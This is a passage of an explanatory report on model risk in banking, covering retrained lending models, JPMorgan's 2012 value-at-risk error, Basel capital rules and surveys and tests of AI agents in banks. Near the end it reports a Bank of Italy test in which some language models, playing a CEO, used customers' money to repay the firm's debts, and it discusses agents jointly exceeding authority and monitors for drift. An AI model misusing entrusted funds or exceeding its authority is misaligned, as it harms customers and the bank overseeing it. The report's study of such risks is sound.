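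Earnest must also keep an inventory of its models, including the data and settings behind each one and the dates it was in use. For every application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used the prediction and what it decided. If it made the loan, it must also record the loan's price and whether the borrower later fell behind or defaulted. The Attorney General imposed these duties to prevent discrimination, but a bank needs the same records to find out whether the loans made using its model carry more risk than the board accepted.

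### Small loans that add up to too much risk

Suppose a bank lets a model grant personal loans of €10,000. The board has decided that it will accept an expected loss of at most €6 million on a year's lending. The bank grants 40,000 loans, and each is within the model's authority. Expected loss is

$$EL = N \times A \times PD \times LGD$$

where $N$ is the number of loans, $A$ is the amount of each, $PD$ is the share of borrowers who default and $LGD$ (loss given default) is the share of the money that the bank fails to recover. If 2% of borrowers default and the bank loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the expected loss is

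$$40{,}000 \times €10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.60 = €4.8 \text{ million}$$

Suppose the bank retrains the model on recent data, and the new version approves more borrowers of a type that defaults more often. At a default rate of 3%, the expected loss rises to €7.2 million. The bank has still lent €400 million in loans of the same size, and no loan has broken a rule, but the expected loss is €1.2 million over the board's limit, which allows a default rate of only 2.5%.

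The riskier loans might be more profitable if the bank charges enough interest on them. That could be a good reason to raise the board's limit, but the board should make that decision itself rather than have the change result from retraining a model.

### How soon the bank could find out

In this example, the bank retrains the model just before January and then grants a twelfth of the 40,000 loans on the first day of each month. A loan counts as defaulted once a payment is 90 days late, so January's borrowers cannot default before May. The 3% of borrowers who default in this example all do so within a year of borrowing, with defaults spread evenly over the months in which they can occur.

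| Measure | Earliest useful sign | Loans granted by then |
|---|---|---|
| Risk mix of new loans, graded by the old model | End of January | 3,333 |
| Payments 30 days late | Early March | 10,000 |
| Defaults grouped by month of lending | End of July | 23,333 |
| Defaults as a share of all 40,000 loans, once above 2% | April of the second year | 40,000 |
| Estimated losses on defaulted loans, once above €6 million | June of the second year | 40,000 |

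The fastest measure does not wait for anyone to miss a payment. Suppose the old model sorted borrowers into three grades with default rates of 1%, 2.5% and 5%, and that before retraining the grades made up 50%, 40% and 10% of loans. That gives the original 2%. After retraining, the shares are 25%, 40% and 35%, which gives 3%. Lenders often measure such a change with the population stability index:

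$$PSI = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the share of new loans in grade $i$ and $b_i$ is the earlier share. Here it comes to 0.49, and by a common rule of thumb anything above 0.25 calls for investigation.

The bank must grade the loans with the old model or compare applicants' raw characteristics, such as income and existing debt. The retrained model approves the riskier borrowers because it scores them as low-risk, so its scores might not change. An expected loss calculated from those scores would then also stay close to €4.8 million.

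An approval trigger could use the same comparison. The board's limit is equivalent to €500,000 of expected loss a month, and by the old model's estimates the new loans add €600,000. A trigger based on the monthly pace would go off after the first batch, while one based on the running total would go off only in October, when the total reached €6 million. Either could be a false alarm, since the bank presumably retrained the model expecting the new version to be better. The bank could sensibly cap its lending to borrowers on whom the two versions disagree until it has evidence from repayments.

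The first such evidence is late payments, though some borrowers who miss a payment soon catch up. Defaults are more reliable, as long as the bank compares loans of the same age. By the end of July, the bank would have 75 defaults, compared with the 50 expected at the old rate. If borrowers default independently, a gap that large would very rarely occur by chance.

The default rate for the whole portfolio is much less useful, because new loans have had little time to default. At the end of December the bank would have 450 defaults among 40,000 loans, or 1.1%. A board that expected 2% might take this as good news. An automated system can lend very fast, and the faster a bank lends, the more its newest loans lower this rate.

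Rising unemployment can also cause drift. If the new borrowers look just like last year's, neither version of the model will show a change in the mix of borrowers, and the bank has to rely on late payments and defaults, or on economic forecasts.

None of these measures would have caught Wells Fargo's error, because they track the loans a bank has granted and its losses. In the filing that disclosed the 870 wrongly refused customers, Wells Fargo also described its credit results as solid. It was writing off loans at a rate of only 0.29% a year, and its share of non-performing assets was the lowest since 2008. To find wrongful refusals, a bank has to regularly sample the applications it turned down and recalculate them independently of the software that refused them.

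## Capital: JPMorgan's risk model of 2012 and the rules on internal models

Wells Fargo's faulty software harmed individual borrowers, but a fault in the software that measures a bank's risk affects every business that relies on the measurement, even if nobody makes an unauthorised loan or trade. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, adopted a new model that halved the measured risk of one of its divisions. The division's traders then took on far more risk, and one portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank had formally approved the model, which used conventional mathematics in spreadsheets, not AI.

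### Why errors in measuring risk are so serious

Regulators set a bank's minimum capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments adjusted for risk. The basic international minimum is 8%, plus further buffers. At the 8% minimum, a bank that counts €100 of safe mortgages as €30 needs €2.40 of capital for them, while €100 of riskier company loans counted in full requires €8. With a supervisor's permission, large banks can calculate these weights with their own software, known as internal models.

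A bank uses its internal model to calculate how much capital it must hold to absorb losses, and often uses the same or closely related figures to set each desk's limits. A model that understates risk therefore lowers the capital requirement and often loosens the limits too. The bank can then pay out the capital it no longer seems to need, or lend more against it. An unapproved loan of $400,000 can lose little more than that amount, but an unapproved change to a capital model weakens the bank's protection against losses on everything the model covers. Managers may not notice, because the reports they use to monitor risk rely on the same model.

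### Value at risk

The limit at the centre of the JPMorgan case used value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a fixed period at a stated level of confidence. If $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the level of confidence, VaR is the smallest amount for which

$$P(L > VaR_\alpha) \le 1 - \alpha$$

A one-day VaR of $95 million at 95% confidence means that the bank expects to lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR does not measure how far the losses on those days could exceed $95 million.

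To estimate its 95% value-at-risk (VaR), the loss expected to be exceeded on one trading day in twenty, JPMorgan averaged the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). If losses follow a bell curve, the average of this worst eighth is almost exactly equal to the 95% VaR, at about 1.65 standard deviations. The method also relies on markets continuing to behave as they did over the past year.

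### A breached limit and a new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of surplus deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work much like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The portfolio's net face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. In December, the bank told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets so that the bank would need less capital.

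The most direct way to cut risk-weighted assets is to sell risky positions. On 22 December, Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading, sent the head of the CIO a plan to cut them by $13 billion. Model changes would provide $7 billion of the cut, and shrinking the portfolio only $2 billion. Martin-Artajo had also asked Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders but had never designed a VaR model, to design a new one.

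On 16 January 2012, the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days. Notices of the breach reached the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as they should have. CIO staff proposed the new model as the main remedy and predicted that it would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%. On 23 January, Dimon and the chief risk officer each replied "I approve" to an email, raising the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They expected the model to be ready by then. Dimon later told the subcommittee that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk managers.

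The bank approved the model on 30 January and applied it from 27 January. For 27 January, the old model put the CIO's VaR at $132 million and the new one put it at $66 million. The bank left the CIO's limit at $95 million, despite a recommendation to lower it to $70 million when the model changed. By 6 April, the old model would have put VaR at $192 million, about twice the limit. The new one put it at $68 million, so the CIO was still officially within its limit.

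By the end of March, the traders had tripled the portfolio to $157 billion. On 10 May, JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the quarter, according to a later SEC order on the bank's disclosure controls. The bank went back to its old model the same day. The portfolio's losses for the year reached $4.4 billion by the end of June and at least $6.2 billion by December.

### The spreadsheet errors

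Hagan ran the model himself. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he never received enough money to build a database for it, so he typed trading data into several spreadsheets every day, which often took hours. JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which had to approve the model, called this process "error prone" but approved the model anyway, relying on a plan to automate the calculation. Nobody set a deadline or checked on progress, and the CIO never automated it. The model also contained a component that the reviewers had not tested or approved.

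JPMorgan set up a management task force to investigate the losses, and its January 2013 report describes a simple mistake. A formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error made every such change look half as large as it was. For example, if the rate at which companies are expected to default rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the formula would show a rise of 4.8% (0.2 divided by 4.2) instead of 9.5% (0.2 divided by 2.1).

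The task force concluded that this error probably halved the volatility in the model and lowered the VaR. The error may not explain the whole fall, because the new model also used a different method from the old one.

### Why approval did not protect the bank

There was a reasonable case for replacing the old model. Hagan pointed out that the bank had not lost more than its VaR on any day in the previous year, although losses should exceed an accurate VaR on 12 or 13 days a year. If the model were accurate and each day's result independent, the chance of no such day in a year would be about three in a million. This record covers the whole bank, not just the CIO's portfolio, but it suggests that the bank's VaR was too high for that year's markets.

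However, a more accurate model is not a reason to take more risk. If a new model gives half the old figure for the same portfolio, the bank has to halve the limit to keep its risk unchanged. JPMorgan would have had to cut the CIO's limit from $95 million to about $47.5 million. Even the proposed limit of $70 million would have allowed as much risk as $140 million under the old model, nearly 50% more than before. As in the example of the retrained lending model, the extra risk resulted from the change of model, not from a decision about risk appetite.

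The reviewers also had a clear warning that something was wrong, because the new model gave lower VaR figures than the old one. In a paper explaining the method, Hagan had called it "conservative" and expected it to give higher figures. He later told the subcommittee that he had never fully understood the old model and did not know exactly why his own gave lower results. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time the reviewers did not compare the two models' results. Nine months earlier, American supervisors had issued guidance asking banks for "effective challenge" of their models.

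The people whose trading the limit was meant to restrain had too much influence over how its risk was measured. Martin-Artajo commissioned the model, an analyst who reported to him built and ran it, and he told that analyst to "keep the pressure on" the reviewers. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result. Some of the CIO's own risk managers did not feel able to ask hard questions. JPMorgan's traders could not change a limit directly, as Citigroup's equity derivatives traders could, but they achieved much the same thing by getting the measure changed.

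The subcommittee concluded that JPMorgan should have obtained approval for the model from its supervisor, the OCC, but had not. The bank had, however, sent the OCC notices that a new model would sharply reduce the CIO's VaR, and the OCC asked no questions about them at the time.

A sound VaR model might not have prevented the losses. The CIO breached its risk limits and loss warnings more than 330 times between January and April 2012, on five measures, and the bank largely ignored the breaches or raised the limits. Its traders also hid losses by valuing their positions at unusually favourable prices. The bank might also have ignored warnings from an accurate VaR model. An OCC official, however, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that without the hurried approval the traders would have had to reduce their risk. The VaR breach was harder to ignore than most because it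 affected the whole bank's limit and reached the chief executive, but he raised the limit when it reached him in January.

### The warning that the CIO dismissed

Another model showed the danger much more clearly. The Comprehensive Risk Measure estimates how much certain credit portfolios could lose over a year in very bad markets, and it helps determine the capital requirement. Its estimate rose from about $2 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion on 22 February. The CIO's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The head of the bank's model group replied that the latest rise came from a $33 billion increase in the CIO's positions.

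The bank eventually lost almost exactly this amount, partly by luck, because the measure estimated the loss in roughly the worst year in a hundred rather than forecasting the loss for 2012. It still gave the right direction and rough size of the risk. Technical problems had delayed the figures until early March, but the traders made some of their largest purchases after that.

Hagan then suggested a way to lower the capital requirement without selling anything. The portfolio consisted of two books, each with its own capital calculation. In an email headed "Optimizing regulatory capital", he proposed dividing the positions between the books to get the lowest total requirement. Two colleagues phoned to warn him against putting such ideas in email. The bank eventually let him choose the initial split on this basis, but did not allow him to move positions afterwards.

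An AI agent told to minimise capital could search through such combinations far faster than Hagan could. A bank that gives an agent this task should decide in advance which classifications are legitimate and not let the agent change them.

According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, a board committee later recommended that directors receive more systematic reports on model approvals and on how managers respond to breached limits. The board cut Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, half of what he received for 2011.

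The subcommittee called for investigation of models that substantially lower measured risk. A bank could build this into its approval process for models. If a new model cut measured risk by more than, say, 10%, the bank would automatically reduce the related limits in proportion until someone outside the business had explained the difference.

### The Basel formula for mortgages

Most banks need far more capital for loans than for trading. The Basel Committee has a formula for the capital required on mortgages, which EU law also uses. A bank with permission to use internal models estimates how likely a group of similar borrowers is to default and how much it would lose if they did. The formula then gives the capital required:

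$$K = LGD \times \left[\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(PD) + \sqrt{R}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right) - PD\right]$$

where $K$ is the capital as a share of the loan, and $PD$ (here over one year) and $LGD$ mean the same as in the formula for expected loss. $R$ measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and the rules fix it at 0.15 for mortgages. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, and $\Phi^{-1}$ does the reverse.

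The term containing the fraction converts the normal default rate into the rate in a year so bad that, under the formula's assumptions, it should occur only once in a thousand years. The formula then subtracts the normal default rate because capital is meant for losses beyond the expected ones, which banks are supposed to cover through provisions and the interest they charge.

For a default probability of 1%, the fraction is

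$$\frac{-2.326 + 0.3873 \times 3.090}{0.9220} \approx -1.225$$

This corresponds to a default rate of 11.0% in the bad year. Subtracting the normal 1% leaves 10.0%, and if the bank loses 25% of each defaulted loan, it needs capital of about 2.5%. The table compares this case with one where the default probability is 2%.

| Step | 1% default probability | 2% default probability |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the bad year | 11.0% | 17.6% |
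| After subtracting the normal default rate | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Capital as a share of the loans | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Capital on €10 billion of loans | €251 million | €391 million |

A difference of one percentage point in the estimated default probability therefore changes the required capital by about €140 million.

### How drift changes capital without a decision

Suppose the correct default probability for these mortgages is 2%, but the bank retrains its model and the new version estimates 1%. The capital requirement falls by €140 million, although nobody decided that the bank should hold less capital. A manager who looks at the reports should at least notice the drop and ask what caused it.

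The opposite sequence is harder to notice. Suppose the correct figure was 1% when the bank approved the model, but borrowers have since become riskier in ways the model does not detect. The bank should now hold €391 million, but the model still gives €251 million. Because the reported requirement has not changed, an alarm triggered only by changes in it would not go off.

Either error can grow if the bank lends more because of it. A bank with €391 million of capital for these loans would think it had €140 million to spare. At a capital requirement of 2.5%, €391 million would support about €15.6 billion of mortgages. But if the true default probability is 2%, those mortgages require about €610 million, almost €220 million more than the bank has. Other buffers might cover the gap, but the board would have accepted a much thinner margin of safety without knowing it. Drift can also make a bank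 hold too much capital, which is safer but may make mortgages more expensive.

Comparing predicted and actual defaults should eventually reveal the problem. If the €10 billion consisted of 50,000 mortgages of €200,000 each, the model would predict 500 defaults a year and the bank would see about 1,000. But EU rules base the default probability on a long-run average, so 1,000 defaults in one year could reflect a bad year rather than a faulty model. If a faulty model would force the bank to raise more capital, the bank has a reason to blame the bad year. Risk staff should therefore agree in advance how many defaults would count as evidence against the model.

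The latest Basel rules also limit how far internal models can reduce capital. Once the rules are fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the amount calculated with regulators' standard weights. Because this floor applies only to the total, a bank well above it could still hold far too little capital for one portfolio.

### What EU law requires of managers

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The July 2025 edition of its guide to internal models lists the parts of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation under which banks need its permission to use such models to calculate capital requirements (ECB, 2025). For credit risk, this is Article 143, which also requires banks to get permission for material changes and to report all others. The retrained mortgage model would at least have to go through this process,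 but a model that drifts because borrowers change would not, since the bank has not altered anything.

Article 174 covers banks that use statistical models to rate borrowers. The models must predict well and rest on representative data, and banks must validate them regularly. People must also review the ratings, look for errors caused by the model's weaknesses and consider relevant information that it leaves out. The bank must document how it combines their judgement with the model's results. Reviewers could not reconsider 50,000 mortgages individually, so in practice they would have to concentrate on samples, groups of similar loans and unusual cases.

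Human judgement is only a safeguard if the people exercising it are independent. At JPMorgan, people dismissed the model's $6.3 billion estimate, which was closer to the truth than their own judgement. Article 190 partly addresses this by requiring a credit risk control unit independent of the staff who grant loans.

Under Article 189, senior management and either the management body (in most banks, the board) or one of its committees must approve all material aspects of the rating and estimation processes. The approvers must understand the rating systems in general and the reports based on them in detail. Senior managers must also have a good understanding of how the systems are designed and work, and must tell the management body about material changes. Articles 174 and 189 apply to credit models, so they would not have covered JPMorgan's VaR model even in Europe, where trading models have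 separate rules.

Article 189 is stronger than a signature requirement because it includes a duty to understand the system. If a European bank approved a mortgage model the way JPMorgan's executives raised the VaR limit, a supervisor could ask the directors to explain what they had approved. The rule still depends on supervisors asking such questions, which the OCC failed to do in January 2012.

### Machine learning in capital models

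Machine learning makes the duty to understand a model harder to meet, because a model may combine hundreds of variables in ways that no person chose. The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide because banks had asked for clarification. The guide sets out how the ECB interprets the law but is not a law. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the section aims to ensure that machine-learning models are adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity.

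The second of these expectations gives banks a reason to keep a simple model if it works almost as well as a complex one. Suppose a bank replaces a 15-variable mortgage scorecard with a machine-learning model that uses 400 variables. If the new model is barely better at identifying the borrowers who default but cuts the capital requirement by a fifth, the bank should have trouble justifying the change, because a lower requirement is not evidence of better performance.

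Explainability would have helped at JPMorgan, where even the designer could not say exactly why the new model gave lower results. It would not necessarily have exposed the faulty formula, because an explanation of the method can be correct while the spreadsheet calculates something else. To catch such an error, a second team could write the calculation independently, run it on the same data and compare the results. The same test works for a machine-learning model's data processing and final capital calculation, even if nobody can fully explain the steps between them.

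The guide also clarifies the responsibilities of senior management and the management body for ensuring that applications to use credit models are ready before they go to the ECB (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB revises guide to internal models*, 2025). This should discourage banks from treating the supervisor's review as the first serious test of a model.

Permission to use a model covers only the calculation of capital, so an AI agent that acted on the result would need its own delegated authority. Researchers have tested an agent on a related task, managing the cash a bank needs for payments.

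## AI agents in banks: what they may do and how they behave in tests

The agent in that test could recommend payments but not make them. Most AI agents in banks have similarly little authority. They look things up, draft documents and suggest actions, and employees decide. Researchers have given agents more freedom in simulations, but with invented customers and no real money.

### How much authority agents have

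The newest official UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey of banks and other financial firms that it runs with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey of the same name. Part of the rise may reflect changes in the mix of firms and the scope of the questions.

Only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire in the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of them had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Another 14% planned to do so within a year. Just 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute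 trades or start payments, even counting their future plans.

In the 2024 survey, 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions and a further 55% involved some automated decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The other 2% figure counts firms rather than uses, so comparing the two cannot show whether autonomy has grown.

Long before agents existed, banks let conventional models make small decisions, such as declining a card payment or raising a credit limit. These models act alone but do not plan their own steps, so a question about agents probably leaves them out. The low figure for agents therefore also does not mean that people make nearly all the decisions.

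In Hong Kong, the securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026. Six groups (30%) used agents and another 25% were piloting them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The agents retrieved data, drafted text, wrote software and helped with operations and some trading-related work. The gap between 30% in Hong Kong and 80% in Britain may reflect which firms answered and what they counted as an agent, more than which market is ahead.

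The Hong Kong survey also found that 90% of the groups had connected AI tools to their internal systems. A connected agent can do more damage than a chatbot that employees consult in a separate window, even if both use the same model. The regulator wants controls that match an agent's permissions and the harm it could cause, rather than a person approving every output or action.

Many firms do not control the models they use. Outside suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems in the British survey and 53% of those the firms rated most important. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models account for 54% of the reported relationships with such suppliers. If one of them replaces a model, approvals at many firms could become outdated at the same time. Many firms also described their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.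 A bank that has not tested such a plan may be unwilling to use its kill switch.

### What agents do in banks now

In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board said banks were cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in customer-facing and market-facing business, because the results can be hard to explain and the risks are higher. It found little evidence that generative AI was trading fully autonomously. However, financial institutions were exploring agents that scan the news, look for trading opportunities and prepare order instructions. If a trader only has to press a button to send those orders, the bank is close to autonomous trading.

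The fraud-rule agent mentioned earlier is the clearest example of an agent with real influence over a bank's decisions. A large international bank built it in three months on top of systems that already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking. The agent runs continuously and judges how serious a suspicious pattern is before it proposes a rule to the bank's fraud analysts. It has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year from the same period a year earlier.

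The agent may not be the only cause of that fall, because the bank may have improved other defences and criminals may have changed their methods. The case study also does not report how many proposals the analysts rejected or how many genuine payments the rules blocked. At a bank that handles five million genuine payments a day, a rule that wrongly blocked one in a thousand would block 5,000 a day. Besides judging whether the explanation for a rule is plausible, the analysts could run the rule on last month's payments before approving it, to see how many genuine ones it would have blocked.

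Other banks use agents on a large scale but mainly for preparatory work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that the banks reported themselves. At the Singaporean bank DBS, about 1,500 employees use agents to draft credit assessments. At the American bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on an internal platform, Eliza, which has its own process for approving releases.

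With so many people building agents, a bank needs an approval process to avoid running unapproved ones. A shared platform helps because the bank can set limits once for every agent on it. But it can also spread mistakes. If a template for new agents gives them access to too much data, every agent made from it has the same fault, and approving the agents one by one would not reveal how widespread the problem is.

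None of these accounts describes an agent making a major decision without approval. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because banks are more likely to offer regulators their successes as case studies than their failures. Better evidence may come from the FCA, which confirmed in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses.

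### An agent that manages payment money

Large banks pay each other through systems that settle each payment individually and immediately, such as Fedwire in the United States. To make these payments, a bank can borrow from the central bank for the day by pledging collateral, and it can reuse money it receives from other banks. Borrowing too much ties up collateral that the bank could use elsewhere. If it borrows too little, it has to delay payments, and in an extreme case banks all wait for each other's money and payments stop.

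Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested whether a general-purpose AI model could advise a bank on this problem. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper. They used o3, an OpenAI model designed to reason through problems step by step, and gave it no special training in payments. They described a situation in a written prompt and asked the model what it would do.

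In the first scenario, the bank has $10 available and two payments of $1 waiting. An urgent payment of $10 may arrive in the next period. If the bank makes even one of the small payments, it cannot make the urgent payment without finding more money. The model recommended delaying the small payments.

Whether that is the right decision depends on the costs. If $p$ is the probability that the urgent payment arrives, $C$ is the cost of making it late and $c$ is the cost of delaying the small payments, then a bank that expects no other money should wait if

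$$pC > c$$

For example, if delaying the small payments costs $50 and delaying the urgent one costs $5,000, the bank should wait whenever the probability exceeds 1%. The figure for $C$ reflects how much risk of a late payment the bank will accept, so management should set it when approving such an agent and not leave it to the model.

In the second scenario, the model changed its priorities to account for money the bank expected to receive. In the third, it set aside less money at the start of the day because incoming funds were likely. Its answers stayed consistent when Aldasoro and Desai changed the probabilities or multiplied the amounts. When they added more conditions, the model became slightly less consistent, sometimes giving different answers to the same problem.

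A slight inconsistency matters more to a bank than to a researcher. If an agent handles each payment correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one mistake in 100 payments is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Showing that an agent is much more reliable than this takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that it makes fewer than one mistake in a thousand, a bank would need about 3,000 test cases with no mistakes. The cases would also have to resemble the bank's real payments, including those made on days when things go wrong.

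In a further test, Aldasoro and Desai had an agent based on a newer model, GPT-5, fill in an online form with a series of payment problems. It completed the form by itself and referred possibly abnormal situations to a person. This is encouraging because such referrals make an agent less likely to exceed its mandate, but the agent must first recognise the abnormality. An approval trigger built into the payment system would stop a payment above a set amount even if the agent did not flag it.

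The experiment did not reproduce a real bank's permissions or controls. The agent had no access to money, and the prompts did not describe the rules of any particular payment system. Aldasoro and Desai place the role they tested at the second of five levels of autonomy, where the system recommends and a person acts. At the fifth level, an agent would run the day's payments with minimal oversight. Their results do not show that this would be safe. They also leave to later work the question of how agents at several banks would affect each other. Each agent might sensibly hold back small payments as a precaution, but together they could slow the whole system.

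An agent trusted with a bank's money must also refuse to misuse it. In 2024, researchers at the Bank of Italy told nine language models to play the chief executive of a financial firm and tested whether they would use customers' money to repay the firm's debts. Some models were much more likely to do so than others, and their answers changed with the profits and regulation described in the prompt. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which had no access to any accounts. A real bank would also keep customers' money separate and require more than one person to move it. Still, the differences between models suggest that a bank should repeat such tests whenever a supplier changes the model behind an agent.

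### Lending programs that pass every check and still discriminate

Decisions that each follow the rules can together create more risk than a bank accepts, and they can also lead to unfair lending. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) demonstrate this with a simulation in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They work at an AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, but the simulation does not describe the bank's own lending. Its 200 decision-makers are simple formulas, not language models.

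The simulation has two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy on average. One group has long credit histories. The other has "thin files", with few past loans or bills for a lender to examine, so estimates of these applicants' creditworthiness are less certain. Each program deducts a penalty for this uncertainty. Leaving out random errors, the score is

$$\hat{r} = \mu - \lambda s$$

where $\mu$ is the estimate of creditworthiness, $s$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ is how cautious the program is about uncertainty. The simulation sets $s$ at 0.30 for long histories and 0.65 for thin files, and $\lambda$ starts at about 0.3.

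Two applicants with the same estimated creditworthiness of 0.5 can receive different scores. The one with a long credit history scores 0.41, and the one with a thin file scores 0.305. If the cut-off were 0.35, the program would approve the first and refuse the second. It would still pass the check on its own conduct, which covers only whether applicants with the same score get the same decision, not whether the score itself puts one group at a disadvantage.

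The problem grows because all 200 programs become more cautious in response to the same information about the bank's loan losses. If $\lambda$ rises from 0.3 to 1, the difference between the two applicants' scores grows from 0.105 to 0.35. During the simulation, the gap between the two groups' approval rates widened from 5 to 41 percentage points, and no program failed its check.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues then added a control that monitored the approval rates of all the programs together. When the gap exceeded 5 points, the control reduced the authority of a tenth of the programs and applied a correction that grew with the excess. This kept the gap at about 5.2 points. The control always had the exact figure for the gap and acted on it immediately, but a bank may not know which group each applicant belongs to. The simulation also does not estimate how much business a bank would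 lose through such a control or how many programs would be wrongly restricted.

The simulation is weaker evidence about AI agents than its setting suggests. A single program with the same formula would also put applicants with little credit history at a disadvantage, and the programs did not negotiate with or deceive one another. Using 200 programs mattered mainly because they all reacted to the same signal while the bank checked them one at a time. A fair-lending test of overall results, like the one Earnest must now run every year, could find the gap without new technology. However, a yearly test could find it months too late if the programs change quickly.

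In a second simulation, the same researchers looked for early signs that a group of programs was drifting away from the behaviour a bank had approved. They compared the actual mix of decisions with the expected mix, using the index

$$M_2 = 1 - \frac{D_{JS}}{\ln 2}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two distributions are. The index is 1 if the actual mix is exactly as expected and 0 if the two have nothing in common.

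The index gave a warning a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that checked only for a forbidden action. But the researchers had designed the drift so that the mix of harmless actions changed first. They acknowledge that this gave the index, which tracks the whole mix, an advantage it might not have in a bank.

An index like this can also make a serious change look small. In the earlier example of the retrained lending model, the shift towards riskier grades pushed the expected loss over the board's limit, but $M_2$ would fall only from 1 to about 0.92. A manager shown "92% agreement" could easily take it for good news. The bank would have to work out in advance the index value below which the risk is unacceptable.

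### Describing an agent's authority precisely

A bank can test whether an agent stays within its authority only if that authority is written down. Mike Hsu, who formerly led the OCC as Acting Comptroller, and his colleagues propose a standard description called an Agent Reliability Profile. The proposal is a working draft, and there is no evidence in it yet that banks using the profile have fewer failures.

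A profile applies to one agent as a bank actually runs it, including its model, tools and access rights. It defines the agent's scope $S$ as

$$S = (T,\ O,\ A^+,\ A^-,\ C)$$

where $T$ is the level of autonomy, $O$ is the setting in which the agent may work, $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and $C$ is the set of controls around it. Each part can be tested. The claim about actions fails, for example, if a policy says that an agent may only read customer records but its password also lets it change them.

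The scale of autonomy has five levels:

| Level | What the agent does | If the agent cannot continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but cannot act | A person is already doing the work | Drafts a summary of a company's results |
| T1 | Helps with one action when asked | The person who asked carries on | Drafts an email to a client |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every important action | The person takes over | Fills in a loan application and pauses before each change to the bank's records |
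| T3 | Handles a whole task and asks for help when uncertain | A person takes over after a handover | Closes low-risk alerts about trading and passes on the others |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, within limits that software enforces | Software puts the system into a safe state and notifies a person | Approves or declines card payments in milliseconds |

An agent's level of autonomy does not by itself determine how dangerous it is. Hsu and colleagues also sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to reverse. Reading a file changes nothing, a note in a customer's file can be corrected, and a completed transfer of funds usually cannot be undone. They therefore argue that an agent that works alone but only reads can be less risky than an assistant that drafts a large transfer for a person to approve with one click. The $196 billion order at Citigroup shows that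 such approval may provide little protection.

Several agents together can also do something that none of them may do alone. One agent might retrieve a customer's details, a second prepare a payment from them and a third submit it. A bank that checks only each agent's permissions could find all three in order and miss that together the agents can move money without approval. A profile of the combined system would have to list that ability and the points at which the bank can stop it.

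Profiles would also list the changes that make the bank's approval outdated. A profile would normally be cancelled if the agent gained new tools or wider access, lost an important control, or had its model changed in a way that could alter the behaviour the bank had tested. The bank would still have to judge whether a model change could have that effect, as it would under Han's test of material change.

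The proposal has three levels of evidence. At the first, the bank describes the agent from its own documents and settings without running it. At the second, the bank tests the agent in its own environment, and at the third, an independent assessor does so. The overall rating is the lowest rating for any part of the profile, so an untested claim about the agent's autonomy keeps the overall rating low even if the bank has tested the agent's permissions thoroughly.

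An agent's profile does not cover whether its decisions are fair. Each of the 200 lending programs could have an accurate profile, stay within its permissions and still contribute to the 41-point gap. The bank would need to test the combined results separately.

The proposal is most demanding about human approval. A loan agent that pauses for a signature before every important step is nominally T2, but Hsu and colleagues would classify it as T3 if records show that staff approve its proposals reflexively, because it is then in effect handling the task itself. They would look at how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. They also suggest giving reviewers some deliberately wrong proposals to see how many they catch, and blocking these proposals before they take effect.

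## Human reviewers: whether approval by a person catches errors

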